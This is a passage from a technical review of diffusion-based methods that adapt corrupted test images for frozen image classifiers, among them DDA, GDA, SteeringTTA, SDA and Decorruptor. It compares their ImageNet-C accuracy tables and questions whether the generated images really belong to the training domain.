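Averaging over 4 by 4 blocks removes most of the noise that is independent from pixel to pixel, cutting its standard deviation to a quarter, and leaves the layout of the scene almost unchanged. But fog varies slowly across the picture, so $\phi_D(c)$ is nearly the same as $c$, and the guidance puts back whatever fog the denoiser removes. A loss of contrast behaves similarly. Gao and colleagues suggest that fog and snow also persist because the diffusion model's training set may include such images, in which case the model treats them as ordinary photographs.

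Blur is an intermediate case. It removes fine detail, so $c$ is that detail with its sign reversed. If the blur is narrower than the filter's blocks, little of $c$ survives the filter, and a sharp image and a blurred one satisfy the guidance equally well. The diffusion model must then generate the lost detail. If the blur is wider, it passes through the filter and the guidance preserves it.

Tests with other settings fit this account. With $D=8$ instead of 4, a ResNet-50's accuracy on the adapted images rose from 12.0% to 19.7% for glass blur and from 32.3% to 41.6% for elastic distortion, which warps the picture locally, but fell from 48.7% to 40.4% for shot noise. Halving $w$ also raised accuracy for glass blur and elastic distortion, and lowered it by only half a point for shot noise. No single setting was best for all three, and a user would not normally know which kind of damage to expect.

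### Averaging two predictions

Since the adapted image can be worse than the original, DDA classifies both. If $p_c$ is the probability that the classifier gives to class $c$ for the test image, and $p_c^g$ the probability for the adapted image, the answer is

$$\arg\max_c\;\tfrac12\,(p_c+p_c^g).$$

When the two predictions are averaged, the more confident one usually determines the result. If the classifier gives "fox" 0.30 and "dog" 0.25 on the original image, and "fox" 0.05 and "dog" 0.80 on the adapted image, the averages are 0.175 and 0.525, so the final prediction is "dog". If the generator has ruined the image and the prediction on it is spread over many classes, the prediction on the original determines the result.

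Gao and colleagues also tried more elaborate rules than the simple average. Keeping only the lower-entropy prediction and weighting the average by confidence both worked about as well. Blending the two images before classification was worse, with 23.8% accuracy for a ResNet-50 compared with 29.7% for the simple average.

The table gives their accuracy, in percent, at the most severe level of ImageNet-C. Swin is a family of transformer networks, and ConvNeXt is a family of newer convolutional networks. T and B stand for the tiny and base sizes.

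| Classifier | Undamaged photographs | No adaptation | DiffPure | DDA, adapted image only | DDA with averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.6 | 18.7 | 16.8 | 28.4 | 29.7 |
| Swin-T | 81.2 | 33.1 | 24.8 | 34.6 | 40.0 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 82.1 | 39.3 | 28.8 | 39.3 | 44.2 |
| Swin-B | 83.4 | 40.5 | 28.9 | 38.6 | 44.5 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 83.9 | 45.6 | 32.7 | 42.8 | 49.4 |

DDA beats both alternatives for every classifier, but the adapted image contributes less as the classifier gets stronger. The two largest networks are less accurate on the adapted images alone than on the damaged originals. ConvNeXt-T scores 39.3% on either kind of image and 44.2% when its predictions on the two are averaged, so it must be getting different pictures right in each case. DDA recovers only about a fifth of the lost accuracy for the ResNet-50 and about a tenth for ConvNeXt-B.

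### Where DDA helps and where it fails

Gao and colleagues tested what each part contributes by removing the parts in turn, without averaging the predictions. On shot noise, a ResNet-50 scored 19.5% with noising and denoising alone, 20.7% when generation started from pure random noise and only the guidance carried information about the test image, and 48.7% with both. The noised start and the guidance therefore contribute different things, and neither is enough by itself. On elastic distortion, the scores were 24.5% with noising and denoising alone, 17.7% with guidance alone, and 32.3% with both.

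Gao and colleagues conclude that every step contributes, but in their results guidance lowered the ResNet-50's score on glass blur from 13.9% to 12.0%. Guidance raised the scores of the other two classifiers in this test, Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T, by 3.2 and 4.9 points on the same blur.

The clearest failures are on fog and contrast, where accuracy without averaging drops far below that of the unadapted classifier. *SteeringTTA* (Yu, Oh and colleagues, 2025) reran DDA with a ResNet-50 on 500 images for each type of corruption. On the four weather corruptions together, the unadapted classifier scored 28.5%, the adapted images alone 22.7%, and the average of both predictions 30.2%. On noise, where the original images are almost useless, averaging lowered accuracy by 1.3 points. On fog, DDA with averaging still scored below the unadapted classifier in this sample, at 18.6% against 21.4%.

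DDA's gains extended only partly to ImageNet-C-bar, a second corruption set with ten types of damage chosen to be unlike those in ImageNet-C. DDA raised the ResNet-50's accuracy from 25.8% to 29.4%, but lowered Swin-T's from 44.2% to 43.8% and ConvNeXt-T's from 47.2% to 46.3%. DiffPure lowered the accuracy of those two newer networks by about 15 points each, so DDA avoided most of the harm that denoising can do to them but gave no benefit. On ImageNet-W, which adds a watermark to ordinary ImageNet photographs, DDA raised a ResNet-50's accuracy by more, from 47.4% to 58.3%.

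One way to improve on DDA is to fit the filter to each image. According to Niu and colleagues, FDD predicts high-pass and low-pass filters from each input to preserve shape and colour for tasks such as segmentation. *FOCUS* (Tjio, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) guides the denoising with learned frequency information that varies across the image. Either approach could treat a thin pole differently from the sky behind it, which a fixed filter can't do.

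### Style and content as separate goals

Frequency is a poor guide to what should change in a sketch or a painting. In a pencil sketch of a dog, the outline is fine detail and the white paper is broad layout, so DDA's filter tends to preserve the paper. *GDA* (Tsai, Chen and colleagues, 2024) replaces the filter with three terms, all computed on the clean estimate $\hat x_0$ at each denoising step.

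The style term uses CLIP, a model that maps images and text into a shared space where matching pairs lie close together. It measures the similarity

$$s_{\text{style}}=\frac{E_{\text{img}}(\hat x_0)\cdot E_{\text{txt}}(r)}{\lVert E_{\text{img}}(\hat x_0)\rVert\,\lVert E_{\text{txt}}(r)\rVert}$$

between the estimate and a short prompt $r$ that describes the source domain, such as "photo-realistic". Guidance raises this similarity. The prompt needs no knowledge of the target style, but somebody must be able to describe the source domain in words.

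The content term compares small patches. The diffusion model's own network produces a feature vector $\hat z_i$ for each patch of the estimate and $z_i$ for the same patch of the test image. The loss is

$$\ell_{\text{content}}=-\sum_i\log\frac{\exp(\hat z_i\cdot z_i/\kappa)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(\hat z_i\cdot z_k/\kappa)},$$

where $\kappa$ is a constant that controls how sharply the loss separates patches. It is low when each patch resembles its counterpart more than it resembles patches elsewhere in the picture. The colour of a patch may change, provided that the patch remains recognisable among the others.

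The last term comes from the task model. It is MEMO's loss, the entropy of the classifier's average prediction over several altered copies, computed here on copies of $\hat x_0$. MEMO lowers this entropy by changing the classifier's weights, whereas GDA changes the image. (The published update rule has a plus sign, which would raise the entropy, but the text makes clear that GDA is meant to lower it.) After the last step, GDA uses the adapted image if the classifier's entropy on it is lower than on the original, and otherwise uses the original, instead of averaging the two predictions.

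Tsai and colleagues tested GDA on ImageNet-R (the renditions), 50,000 sketches of ImageNet classes, and ImageNet photographs redrawn in eight artistic styles. The table shows accuracy in percent for two of their four classifiers, a ResNet-50 and CLIP.

| Images and classifier | No adaptation | DiffPure | DDA | GDA without the entropy term | GDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renditions, ResNet-50 | 37.0 | 29.8 | 42.0 | 39.4 | 44.5 |
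| Renditions, CLIP | 72.7 | 71.4 | 70.6 | 73.4 | 76.5 |
| Sketches, ResNet-50 | 23.0 | 13.9 | 23.5 | 23.9 | 25.5 |
| Sketches, CLIP | 50.7 | 48.9 | 44.9 | 51.2 | 55.5 |
| Redrawn photographs, ResNet-50 | 16.5 | 6.1 | 19.2 | 20.1 | 23.0 |
| Redrawn photographs, CLIP | 22.4 | 22.4 | 21.7 | 22.6 | 25.1 |

GDA scores highest in every comparison, but style and content guidance alone add little. On renditions with a ResNet-50, they score below DDA's simple filter, and most of GDA's gain appears only when the entropy term is added. The three terms also depend on one another. On renditions, accuracy was 37.7% without the style term and 37.9% without the content term, hardly better than with no adaptation. The CLIP rows somewhat overstate GDA's benefit, because the same kind of model is used both to assess style during generation and to classify the result.

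The weights of the three terms matter a good deal. On renditions, a style weight of 5,000 gave the 44.5% in the table, while 1,000 gave 38.6%. Tsai and colleagues chose the weights that scored highest on the renditions themselves, and used different weights for sketches. Someone without labels could not choose weights this way, so the gains in practice may be smaller.

GDA modestly outperforms DDA on ImageNet-C. At the highest severity level, GDA scored 31.8% with a ResNet-50, compared with 29.7% for DDA. The scores were 44.8% and 44.2% with ConvNeXt-T, and 42.2% and 40.0% with Swin-T. GDA's result on blur is uncertain, because at the middle severity level one table reports 36.2% with a ResNet-50 and another reports 32.4%. The unadapted network scored about 30.5%. GDA's reported overall average agrees with the 32.4% figure.

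### Features from the classifier

Song and Lai (2023), in *Target to Source*, argue that an image can look right and still lack what the classifier needs, because the diffusion model and the classifier learned different things. Their formal statement of this "model shift" is weak, since it takes a KL divergence between a distribution over images and a distribution over labels. But the practical concern is reasonable, because a classifier may rely on fine texture that barely affects the diffusion model's training loss.

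Their method, GDDA, starts from pure random noise, so everything it knows about the test image $x$ comes through guidance. Each correction follows the gradient of

$$\ell_{\text{detail}}(x,\hat x_0)+\eta\,\lVert x-\hat x_0\rVert^2+d_f(x,\hat x_0).$$

The detail term compares patches, as GDA does. To get the features for this comparison, Song and Lai group the diffusion network's layers by number of channels and add up the layers in each group, which strengthens patterns that recur across layers. The middle term compares raw pixels to preserve the overall colours. Its weight is small, $\eta=0.02$, because exact agreement would restore the corruption. The term $d_f$ uses LPIPS, a distance designed to match human judgements of similarity, to compare the two images' internal features at every layer of the classifier $f$ before the final decision.

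GDDA delays guidance because the clean estimate contains little of use early in generation, and correcting it then introduces errors that a fast sampler magnifies. Guidance begins once the estimate is closer to the test image than the farther of two reference pictures, one all black and one all white. Without this delay, accuracy on ImageNet-C was about nine points lower.

A ResNet-50 scored 37.6% with GDDA, 26.0% with DDA and 23.6% with DiffPure across 19 types of corruption at the highest severity. But this comparison is weak evidence. Song and Lai state that they used 500 images for each type, but their percentages match whole numbers of correct answers out of 98 or 99. With so few images, an accuracy near 50% can shift by five points or more by chance. Their DDA baseline also looks too low. They report 22.4% on Gaussian noise, while Yu, Oh and colleagues obtained 50.4% with the same type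 of classifier at the same severity. GDDA's 54.5% is a small improvement over that figure.

GDDA still did poorly on blur, scoring 10.2% on defocus blur and 15.2% on zoom blur, where DDA did better. Song and Lai say that methods of this kind are not very effective against blur.

### Steering several images at once

DDA follows a single path from noise to image, and that path can go wrong. In an example from Yu, Oh and colleagues, a ResNet-50 labelled a frost-covered photograph of a fire salamander "black and gold garden spider", with the salamander among its top five predictions. After DDA strengthened the frost pattern, the top prediction became "spider web" and the salamander dropped out of the top 25.

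SteeringTTA therefore generates four candidate images in parallel, known as particles, and uses the classifier to favour the better ones. It first classifies the test image and collects the most probable classes until their total probability passes 70%. This candidate set $C$ represents the classes that the classifier considers plausible. Each particle then goes through 50 of DDA's guided steps, and at each step it receives a reward based on its clean estimate $\hat x_t$:

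$$r_t=(1-\alpha)\,\log\sum_{y\in C}p(y\mid\hat x_t)\;+\;\alpha\sum_{y\in C}p(y\mid\hat x_t)\log p(y\mid\hat x_t).$$

The weight $\alpha$ rises steadily from 0 to 1. Early on, the reward is high when the candidate classes together hold most of the probability, which discourages jumps such as the one to "spider web". Later, it is high when the entropy within these classes is low, which favours a single answer.

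At each step, the method multiplies a particle's weight by $\exp\big(\lambda(r_{t-1}-r_t)\big)$, with $\lambda=1$. The intermediate rewards cancel over the run, so the total weight depends on the final reward. When a few particles hold most of the weight, the method redraws all four in proportion to their weights, which duplicates high-weight particles and drops low-weight ones. At the end, it keeps the particle with the highest reward and averages the predictions as DDA does. Unlike GDA, it needs only the classifier's output probabilities, not its gradients.

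The method may seldom redraw particles. Yu, Oh and colleagues put the rewards roughly between −0.25 and 0, so at $\lambda=1$ the reward alone can make one particle's weight at most about 1.3 times another's. The method redraws only when the effective number of particles falls below two, and weights this similar keep it above 3.9. Unless other factors in the weights vary much more, the method amounts to running DDA four times and using the classifier to choose among the results.

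The table shows their full comparison in percent accuracy for a ResNet-50 at the most severe level. "Gradient" is a variant that adds the gradient of the same reward to DDA's correction on a single path. "True label" is SteeringTTA given the right answer, an upper limit that can't be reached in practice.

| Corruption | No adaptation | DiffPure | DDA | Gradient | SteeringTTA | True label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
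| Defocus blur | 12.0 | 2.0 | 12.4 | 12.4 | 12.2 | 12.4 |
| Glass blur | 5.8 | 6.2 | 10.2 | 11.0 | 11.0 | 10.6 |
| Motion blur | 12.8 | 5.6 | 13.0 | 13.2 | 12.8 | 13.4 |
| Zoom blur | 21.2 | 9.8 | 23.4 | 24.4 | 23.8 | 26.0 |
| Contrast | 3.0 | 0.4 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| Elastic distortion | 14.6 | 18.6 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.8 | 34.6 |
| JPEG compression | 43.2 | 43.2 | 50.2 | 50.8 | 49.0 | 50.2 |
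| Pixelation | 30.4 | 24.6 | 47.8 | 51.4 | 49.8 | 51.8 |
| Gaussian noise | 5.2 | 5.0 | 50.4 | 49.0 | 52.6 | 57.4 |
| Impulse noise | 6.0 | 4.4 | 49.6 | 49.2 | 50.6 | 57.4 |
| Shot noise | 8.2 | 6.0 | 51.4 | 50.2 | 53.4 | 58.6 |
| Brightness | 54.8 | 42.6 | 55.0 | 53.6 | 52.8 | 53.8 |
| Fog | 21.4 | 1.6 | 18.6 | 16.4 | 18.4 | 18.2 |
| Frost | 20.8 | 12.8 | 27.6 | 28.2 | 29.4 | 30.8 |
| Snow | 16.8 | 10.0 | 19.4 | 20.6 | 21.6 | 24.4 |
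| Average | 18.4 | 12.9 | 31.1 | 31.0 | 31.6 | 33.5 |

SteeringTTA's lead over DDA is half a percentage point, or about 38 more correct answers out of 7,500. It scored higher in all five subsets of the images, by 0.06 to 0.93 points, but Yu, Oh and colleagues ran each experiment only once. About 70% of DDA's total gain over the unadapted classifier comes from the three kinds of noise. None of the methods improves accuracy much on fog, contrast and most kinds of blur.

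### When the guiding classifier is wrong

GDA, GDDA and SteeringTTA all take guidance from the classifier whose mistakes they are meant to correct. Suppose that, for a picture of a husky, the classifier assigns a probability of 0.4 to "husky" and 0.6 to "wolf". With two classes, the quickest way to lower the entropy is to raise the larger probability, so the correction makes the picture more wolf-like. Averaging over altered copies helps only if some of them tip the classifier toward "husky". GDA's entropy covers all classes, so Yu, Oh and colleagues are not quite accurate when they criticise it for relying on the single top guess, but lowering the entropy does tend to favour whichever class is ahead.

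GDA's final check offers little protection. It accepts the adapted image if entropy has fallen, but the guidance lowers a closely related entropy at every step, so a wolf-like husky would pass. Tsai and colleagues found that entropy moves back toward the level of undamaged photographs, but for the same reason this is weak evidence that the images have returned to the source domain, and the gains in accuracy are better evidence.

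GDDA's feature term does not rely on a guessed label, but it has a related weakness. It pushes the adapted image to produce the same internal features as the test image, and those features led the classifier to its wrong answer. If the corruption caused those features, matching them preserves the error.

SteeringTTA's candidate set is a partial safeguard because it keeps several answers open. Under heavy corruption, however, the true class may rank low. Yu, Oh and colleagues found that a 50% threshold often excluded it, although accuracy was only 0.2 points lower than with a 70% threshold. The reward as printed also fails to separate two different outcomes at the end, when $\alpha$ reaches 1 and only the entropy term counts. This term is close to its maximum of zero both when one candidate has nearly all the probability and when every candidate has almost none.

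The experiment with true labels gives an idea of how much these errors reduce accuracy. Supplying the true labels raised average accuracy from 31.6% to 33.5%. The gain on noise was 5.6 points, so better feedback would help there. On fog, accuracy was 18.2% even with the true labels, below the 21.4% without adaptation. Steering can only choose among images that DDA produces, and DDA's filter keeps the fog in all of them.

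The strength of the guidance matters more than these differences. When Yu, Oh and colleagues multiplied the gradient of their reward by ten, average accuracy fell from 31.0% to 17.9%, slightly below the unadapted classifier's. Accuracy on noise fell from 49.5% to 13.6%. The images showed spurious fine patterns. A gradient can raise the classifier's reward through small pixel changes unrelated to the object. Choosing among finished candidates is less prone to this problem because the classifier never alters the pixels directly.

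*Diffusion-TTA* (2023) adapts the classifier instead of the image. It uses the classifier's predicted probabilities to weight a mix of class descriptions, which then prompts a text-conditioned diffusion model. If the mix describes the image badly, the diffusion model should be less accurate at predicting the noise added to the image, and the method updates the classifier's weights to reduce that error. The feedback comes from a model that did not make the original mistake, but the classifier can no longer stay frozen.

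## Do the generated images really belong to the training domain?

Input adaptation keeps the task model frozen because it assumes that the generator returns images from the source domain. But no diffusion model reproduces its training distribution exactly. The images it produces form their own distribution, the synthetic domain, which is new to a classifier trained only on photographs.

Results on damaged images can't show how much this matters, because a classifier could mislabel an adapted image due to fog that survived the denoising, a change in the object itself, or traces of generation that people don't notice. In *Everything to the Synthetic*, Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ruled out leftover damage by running DDA on ordinary ImageNet validation photographs, which need no adaptation. The photographs looked almost the same afterwards, but with noise up to step 500 of 1,000, Swin-B's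 accuracy fell from 83.4% to 61.6% and ConvNeXt-B's from 83.9% to 65.1%. Higher noise levels lowered accuracy further.

Less noise would presumably do less harm, but it would also leave more of the shift. Guo and colleagues added the same amount of noise to source images and to images with four types of corruption, then compared them using the Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures the distance between two sets of images in a trained network's features. The sets generally became similar enough only beyond step 500.

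*DiffAug* (Sastry, Dumpala and Oore, 2023) reports a similar loss with other classifiers. On ordinary photographs, using only DDA's adapted images lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.2% to 58.1% and a vision transformer's from 83.7% to 67.4%. Averaging the predictions on the original and adapted images, as DDA normally does, brought accuracy back to 74.4% and 81.7%, about two points below where each classifier started. But this recovery depends on the original being easy to classify, and DDA is meant for images that are hard to classify.

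### Fine-tuning on generated images

The remedy that Guo and colleagues propose, synthetic-domain alignment or SDA, accepts that adapted images belong to the synthetic domain and prepares the classifier for them. For ImageNet it works as follows:

1. Generate labelled images with a class-conditional diffusion model, which takes a class as input and produces a picture of it. Guo and colleagues used a model called DiT to make 50 images for each of the 1,000 classes. The requested class serves as the label.
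2. Pass these images through DDA, with the same unconditional diffusion model, noise level and guidance as at test time.
3. Fine-tune a copy $f'$ of the classifier $f$ on the results.
4. Run DDA on each test image $x$ as before, and choose the class $c$ with the highest average probability,
$$\arg\max_c\;\tfrac12\big(f_c(x)+f'_c(G(x))\big).$$

The original classifier still handles the unadapted image, so the system keeps two sets of weights. On eight A100 processors, step 1 took about three hours, step 2 took about six, and fine-tuning took a few minutes.

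SDA falls between input adaptation and weight updating. It changes the weights once, before deployment and without any target data, and is episodic after that. Unlike DDA, it requires access to the task model's weights. Each task model must also be fine-tuned separately, although several models can share one generated dataset. Using a new generator or noise level at test time would probably require fine-tuning again.

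Step 2 is useful even though the images from step 1 are already synthetic, because DiT and DDA's diffusion model differ in architecture and training loss, so each has its own synthetic domain. A classifier fine-tuned only on DiT's images adapts to the wrong generator's domain. The table shows what each step adds. The figures are accuracy in percent, except those for PASCAL VOC-C, a segmentation dataset of corrupted everyday photographs, which are mIoU. CIFAR-10-C is the corrupted version of CIFAR-10.

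| Test and task model | DDA | Fine-tuned without step 2 | SDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C, ResNet-50 | 29.7 | 30.4 | 32.5 |
| ImageNet-C, Swin-T | 40.0 | 39.2 | 42.5 |
| ImageNet-C, ConvNeXt-T | 44.2 | 44.2 | 47.0 |
| ImageNet-W, ResNet-50 | 52.8 | 52.3 | 54.7 |
| ImageNet-W, Swin-T | 65.9 | 65.3 | 67.3 |
| ImageNet-W, ConvNeXt-T | 67.9 | 67.7 | 69.4 |
| CIFAR-10-C, ResNet-18 | 65.3 | 69.8 | 72.4 |
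| PASCAL VOC-C, DeepLabv3 | 38.6 | 38.8 | 39.8 |

On the ImageNet tests, almost all of the gain depends on the second pass, but on CIFAR-10-C, 4.5 of the 7.1 points come from DiT's counterpart alone. Some of that gain may come from more training, since the fine-tuning there used a much higher learning rate and the 50,000 generated images doubled the size of CIFAR-10's training set.

The larger networks gain about as much as the small ones. At the highest severity of ImageNet-C, Swin-B rises from 44.5% to 47.4% and ConvNeXt-B from 49.4% to 51.9%. SDA scores slightly above GDA with a ResNet-50 and a Swin-T, and 2.2 points above it with a ConvNeXt-T.

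Guo and colleagues also tested LLaVA, a language model that accepts images. It had to choose each image's class from four names, which is much easier than choosing from 1,000. They report that SDA beat the earlier diffusion-based methods on this task too.

### What the classifier learns from them

Fine-tuning on one image per class raised the ResNet-50's accuracy to 31.9%, which is most of the gain from 50 per class. Guo and colleagues conclude that the classifier mainly learns the general look of the synthetic domain, which is reasonable because one image per class can't teach it much about 1,000 classes. Doubling the dataset to 100,000 images brought no consistent improvement.

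The choice of the first generator matters little. With a ConvNeXt-B, replacing DiT with Stable Diffusion XL, which was trained on web images, gave the same 51.9%. Better-looking images can even hurt performance. Strengthening DiT's response to the class label makes its images look better but less varied. At the strength that gives the best visual quality, ConvNeXt-T scored 42.4%, below the 44.2% of plain DDA.

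With a ResNet-50, SDA was about five points more accurate than DDA on most kinds of blur and on elastic distortion, and 6.4 points more accurate on pixelation. It was 3.5 points less accurate on Gaussian noise. Fog and contrast remain a problem because the fine-tuning images include neither corruption. On fog, Swin-B scored 59.8% without adaptation, 40.9% with DDA and 42.4% with SDA.

Some of these gains may have little to do with matching the generator. Sastry and colleagues trained classifiers on real photographs noised and then denoised in a single step. On severe corruptions, this raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 28.4% to 31.2% on adapted images and by about as much, from 17.9% to 20.9%, on unadapted ones. Training on denoised images seems to make a classifier more robust in general. Running SDA's fine-tuned classifier on the unadapted test images would show how far this is also true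 of SDA.

The supplement to *Everything to the Synthetic* lists a larger gain for DiffPure, from 32.7% to 46.3% with a ConvNeXt-B. The same network scores 45.6% without adaptation. If this test also averaged in the prediction on the original image, as SDA normally does, that prediction could explain most of the gain.

### Mismatch or lost content?

The test on ordinary photographs avoids several of these complications. Fine-tuning raised accuracy on the adapted photographs at step 500 by 5.5 to 6 points. Adaptation had lowered it by 21.8 points for Swin-B and 18.8 for ConvNeXt-B, so about 16 and 13 points of the loss remain. The supplement reports that SDA leaves accuracy on ordinary ImageNet almost unchanged, at 83.6% for ConvNeXt-B and 83.2% for Swin-B. Because predictions from adapted images alone are much less accurate, these figures must either include the prediction on the original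 image or skip the adaptation.

To see what the missing points could consist of, write $A(f,x)$ for the accuracy of $f$ on images $x$, and let $f^*$ be the best possible classifier for adapted images. The total loss then splits into two parts:

$$A(f,x)-A(f,G(x))=\underbrace{A(f^*,G(x))-A(f,G(x))}_{\text{mismatch}}+\underbrace{A(f,x)-A(f^*,G(x))}_{\text{lost content}} .$$

A better-prepared classifier could recover the accuracy lost to mismatch, but no classifier could recover the accuracy lost with the content, because the adapted image no longer shows what the label depends on. SDA's classifier can't be better than $f^*$, so the 5.5 to 6 points it recovers are a lower limit on the loss from mismatch, and the 16 and 13 points are upper limits on the loss from missing content. The true split depends on how close SDA's classifier comes to $f^*$, which may not be very close, since it is trained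 on adapted DiT images but tested on adapted photographs.

Much of the remainder is probably lost content. In *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data*, Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart (2024) noised and denoised ImageNet photographs without guidance and compared a ConvNeXt-B's responses to each photograph before and after. The early layers' responses changed gradually as the noise increased, but the final class scores changed abruptly at around step 500 of 1,000, the level that SDA and DDA use. Details often survived the change of class. In one example, a dog became a jaguar that kept the dog's paws and ears. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) puts the transition somewhat later, at 60% to 70% of the schedule, based on CLIP features.

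DDA's guidance should usually prevent a dog from turning into a jaguar, since it preserves the coarse layout. It helps less when classes differ in fine detail, and ImageNet includes more than 100 dog breeds. Suppose the noise and the coarse layout together leave a 60% chance that a dog is one kind of terrier and a 40% chance that it is another. A perfect denoiser would draw the first breed 60% of the time and the second 40%, so the picture would show the true breed in only $0.6^2+0.4^2=52\%$ of cases. All of these pictures would belong to the source domain, but almost half would show the wrong breed, and fine-tuning could not fix this.

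The same example shows that a full run of denoising can be worse than stopping early, because always guessing the more likely breed is right 60% of the time. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) found this effect in practice in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, where they classified the clean estimate $\hat x_0$ after a single denoising step. This estimate averages over all the images that could lie behind the noise, so it tends to be blurry and unlike a typical photograph, but standard classifiers were more accurate on it than on the fully denoised image. Carlini and colleagues suggest that each further step adds fresh noise and can only destroy information about the input. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) likewise got its best accuracy on clean ImageNet images by jumping to the final estimate instead of continuing without guidance. A classifier can therefore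 be more accurate on a blurry image than on a realistic one, though the argument doesn't fully carry over to DDA, whose guidance uses the test image again at every step.

Other researchers attribute the loss to mismatch. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, start from the formula for the one-step estimate. If $\epsilon$ is the noise that was added, $\hat\epsilon$ the model's prediction of it, and $\tau$ the noise level relative to the image, then

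$$\hat x_0=x+\tau\,(\epsilon-\hat\epsilon).$$

Any error in the predicted noise therefore ends up in the image, multiplied by $\tau$. On 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, the distance between the original and the denoised version grew steadily with the noise, both in pixels and in LPIPS. Hedayatnia and colleagues call this a covariate shift and train the classifier to withstand it. But an image can also move far from the original without leaving the source domain, as when one terrier turns into another, so the distance alone doesn't show which has happened.

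The two other experiments that retrained the classifier also recovered only a minority of the lost accuracy. In the work of Sastry and colleagues, training on denoised photographs raised accuracy on DDA's versions of ordinary images from 58.1% to 61.0% for the ResNet-50 and from 67.4% to 70.1% for the transformer, which is about a sixth of the accuracy lost to DDA. Carlini and colleagues started with a CIFAR-10 classifier that is normally 97.9% accurate. With a vote over its predictions for noised and denoised copies, it scored 88.1% on clean images before fine-tuning and 91.2% after, so fine-tuning recovered about a third of the loss.

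None of these classifiers was trained on images that DDA produced from real photographs. To separate mismatch from lost content, one could pass ImageNet's training photographs through DDA, with the same noise level and guidance as in the test, and train a classifier on the results with the original labels. Once its accuracy on adapted validation photographs stopped rising, this classifier would be a fair stand-in for $f^*$. The difference between its accuracy and the frozen classifier's would measure the mismatch, and the remaining gap to 83% or 84% would measure the lost content.

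Sastry and colleagues avoided multi-step denoising in training because it can produce a convincing picture of the wrong class, which would then carry a false label. This measurement should include such pictures, because it is meant to count cases where content was lost. The computing time is also moderate. Guo and colleagues needed about six hours for 50,000 images, so ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs would take six or seven days on the same eight processors. As a check that needs less computation, people who know the breeds could label a few hundred adapted photographs without seeing the originals. Where they agree with the original label and the classifier doesn't, the content has survived and the classifier is failing to use it.

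## Can a general image editor do the mapping from a text description?

The methods above all needed source images to train or fine-tune their generators. A general image editor, which changes a picture according to a written instruction such as "make the weather sunny", might not need them. Its training data is a very large collection of web images, which probably includes fog, night scenes and cartoons that were missing from the task model's training data. If the editor follows instructions well enough, a sentence describing the source domain could replace a generator trained on source images.

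### An editor retrained to undo damage

The first attempt, Decorruptor, still relied on source images. In *Efficient Diffusion-Driven Corruption Editor for Test-Time Adaptation*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2024) report that InstructPix2Pix, an early editor of this kind, turns clean pictures into other clean pictures but does badly on damaged ones. Their method follows InstructPix2Pix's training recipe but teaches the editor to repair damage. It fine-tunes Stable Diffusion 1.5 on ImageNet's training photographs.

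Training requires pairs of clean and damaged images. To damage a photograph, Oh and colleagues mix it with fractals and other intricate patterns, using PIXMIX, and add random alterations from SimSiam, a method for learning from unlabelled images. The editor learns to turn many damaged versions of each photograph back into the original. The instruction is always "Clean the image", so it gives the editor no information about a particular picture, and Oh and colleagues say that Decorruptor can be considered an image-to-image translator.

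At test time, Decorruptor starts from pure noise, in a compressed representation of the image that makes each step cheaper. The damaged image $c_I$ and the instruction $c_T$ enter as extra inputs to the network. At each step the network predicts the noise three times, with both inputs, with the image alone and with neither ($\varnothing$), and combines the predictions:

$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon(\varnothing,\varnothing)+\omega_I\big[\epsilon(c_I,\varnothing)-\epsilon(\varnothing,\varnothing)\big]+\omega_T\big[\epsilon(c_I,c_T)-\epsilon(c_I,\varnothing)\big].$$

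The first bracket is the change in the prediction due to the damaged image, and the second is the change due to the instruction. A large $\omega_I$ keeps the result close to the damaged image. Decorruptor lowers $\omega_I$ from 1.8 to 0 during denoising, so the damaged image has the most influence early, when the layout takes shape, and less later, when the network fills in detail.

This takes 20 steps. To reduce them to four, Oh and colleagues train a second network, a consistency model, to give the same output for every point on a denoising path. They take a noisy point, use the 20-step model to estimate a slightly cleaner point on the same path, and penalise the new network if its outputs for the two points differ. At almost no noise, the network must return its input unchanged. So if its outputs agree for all neighbouring points, it maps even the noisiest point to the clean image at the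 end of the path.

With a ResNet-50, a single four-step edit gives 27.5% accuracy, compared with 30.5% for a 20-step edit. But the shorter process makes it practical to generate several edits from different random noise. Decorruptor averages the predictions on these edits, then averages the result with the prediction on the original image, as DDA does with its single adapted image. The table shows accuracy in percent at the most severe level of ImageNet-C.

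| Classifier | No adaptation | DDA | One 20-step edit | Four 4-step edits | Eight 4-step edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 18.7 | 29.7 | 30.5 | 32.8 | 34.2 |
| Swin-T | 33.1 | 40.0 | 37.8 | 39.7 | 41.1 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 39.3 | 44.2 | 42.2 | 44.0 | 45.2 |
| Swin-B | 40.5 | 44.5 | 42.5 | 44.7 | 46.1 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 45.6 | 49.4 | 46.6 | 48.6 | 49.8 |

With one edit, Decorruptor beats DDA only for the ResNet-50. It needs eight edits to beat DDA for all five classifiers, and its lead for the newer networks is then at most 1.6 points.

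The averages don't show that Decorruptor and DDA differ in which kinds of damage they help with. DDA's filter preserves fog and low contrast, but Decorruptor has no such filter. With four edits, a ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 19.1% to 35.2% on fog and from 3.6% to 30.6% on low contrast. Accuracy barely improved on glass, motion and zoom blur, and it fell slightly on pixelated and JPEG-compressed images.

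On ImageNet-C-bar, where DDA hardly helped, four edits raised the ResNet-50 from 25.8% to 47.1% and the ConvNeXt-T from 47.2% to 58.6%. The set includes plasma noise, checkerboards and concentric waves, which probably resemble the patterns mixed in during training. The choice of training damage matters. The 20-step model scored 28.2% on ImageNet-C when trained with PIXMIX alone and 20.4% with SimSiam's alterations alone, which is less than two points above no adaptation. Decorruptor can undo damage it has never seen, but its designers still had to guess roughly what damage to expect.

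### One known source instead of many unknown targets

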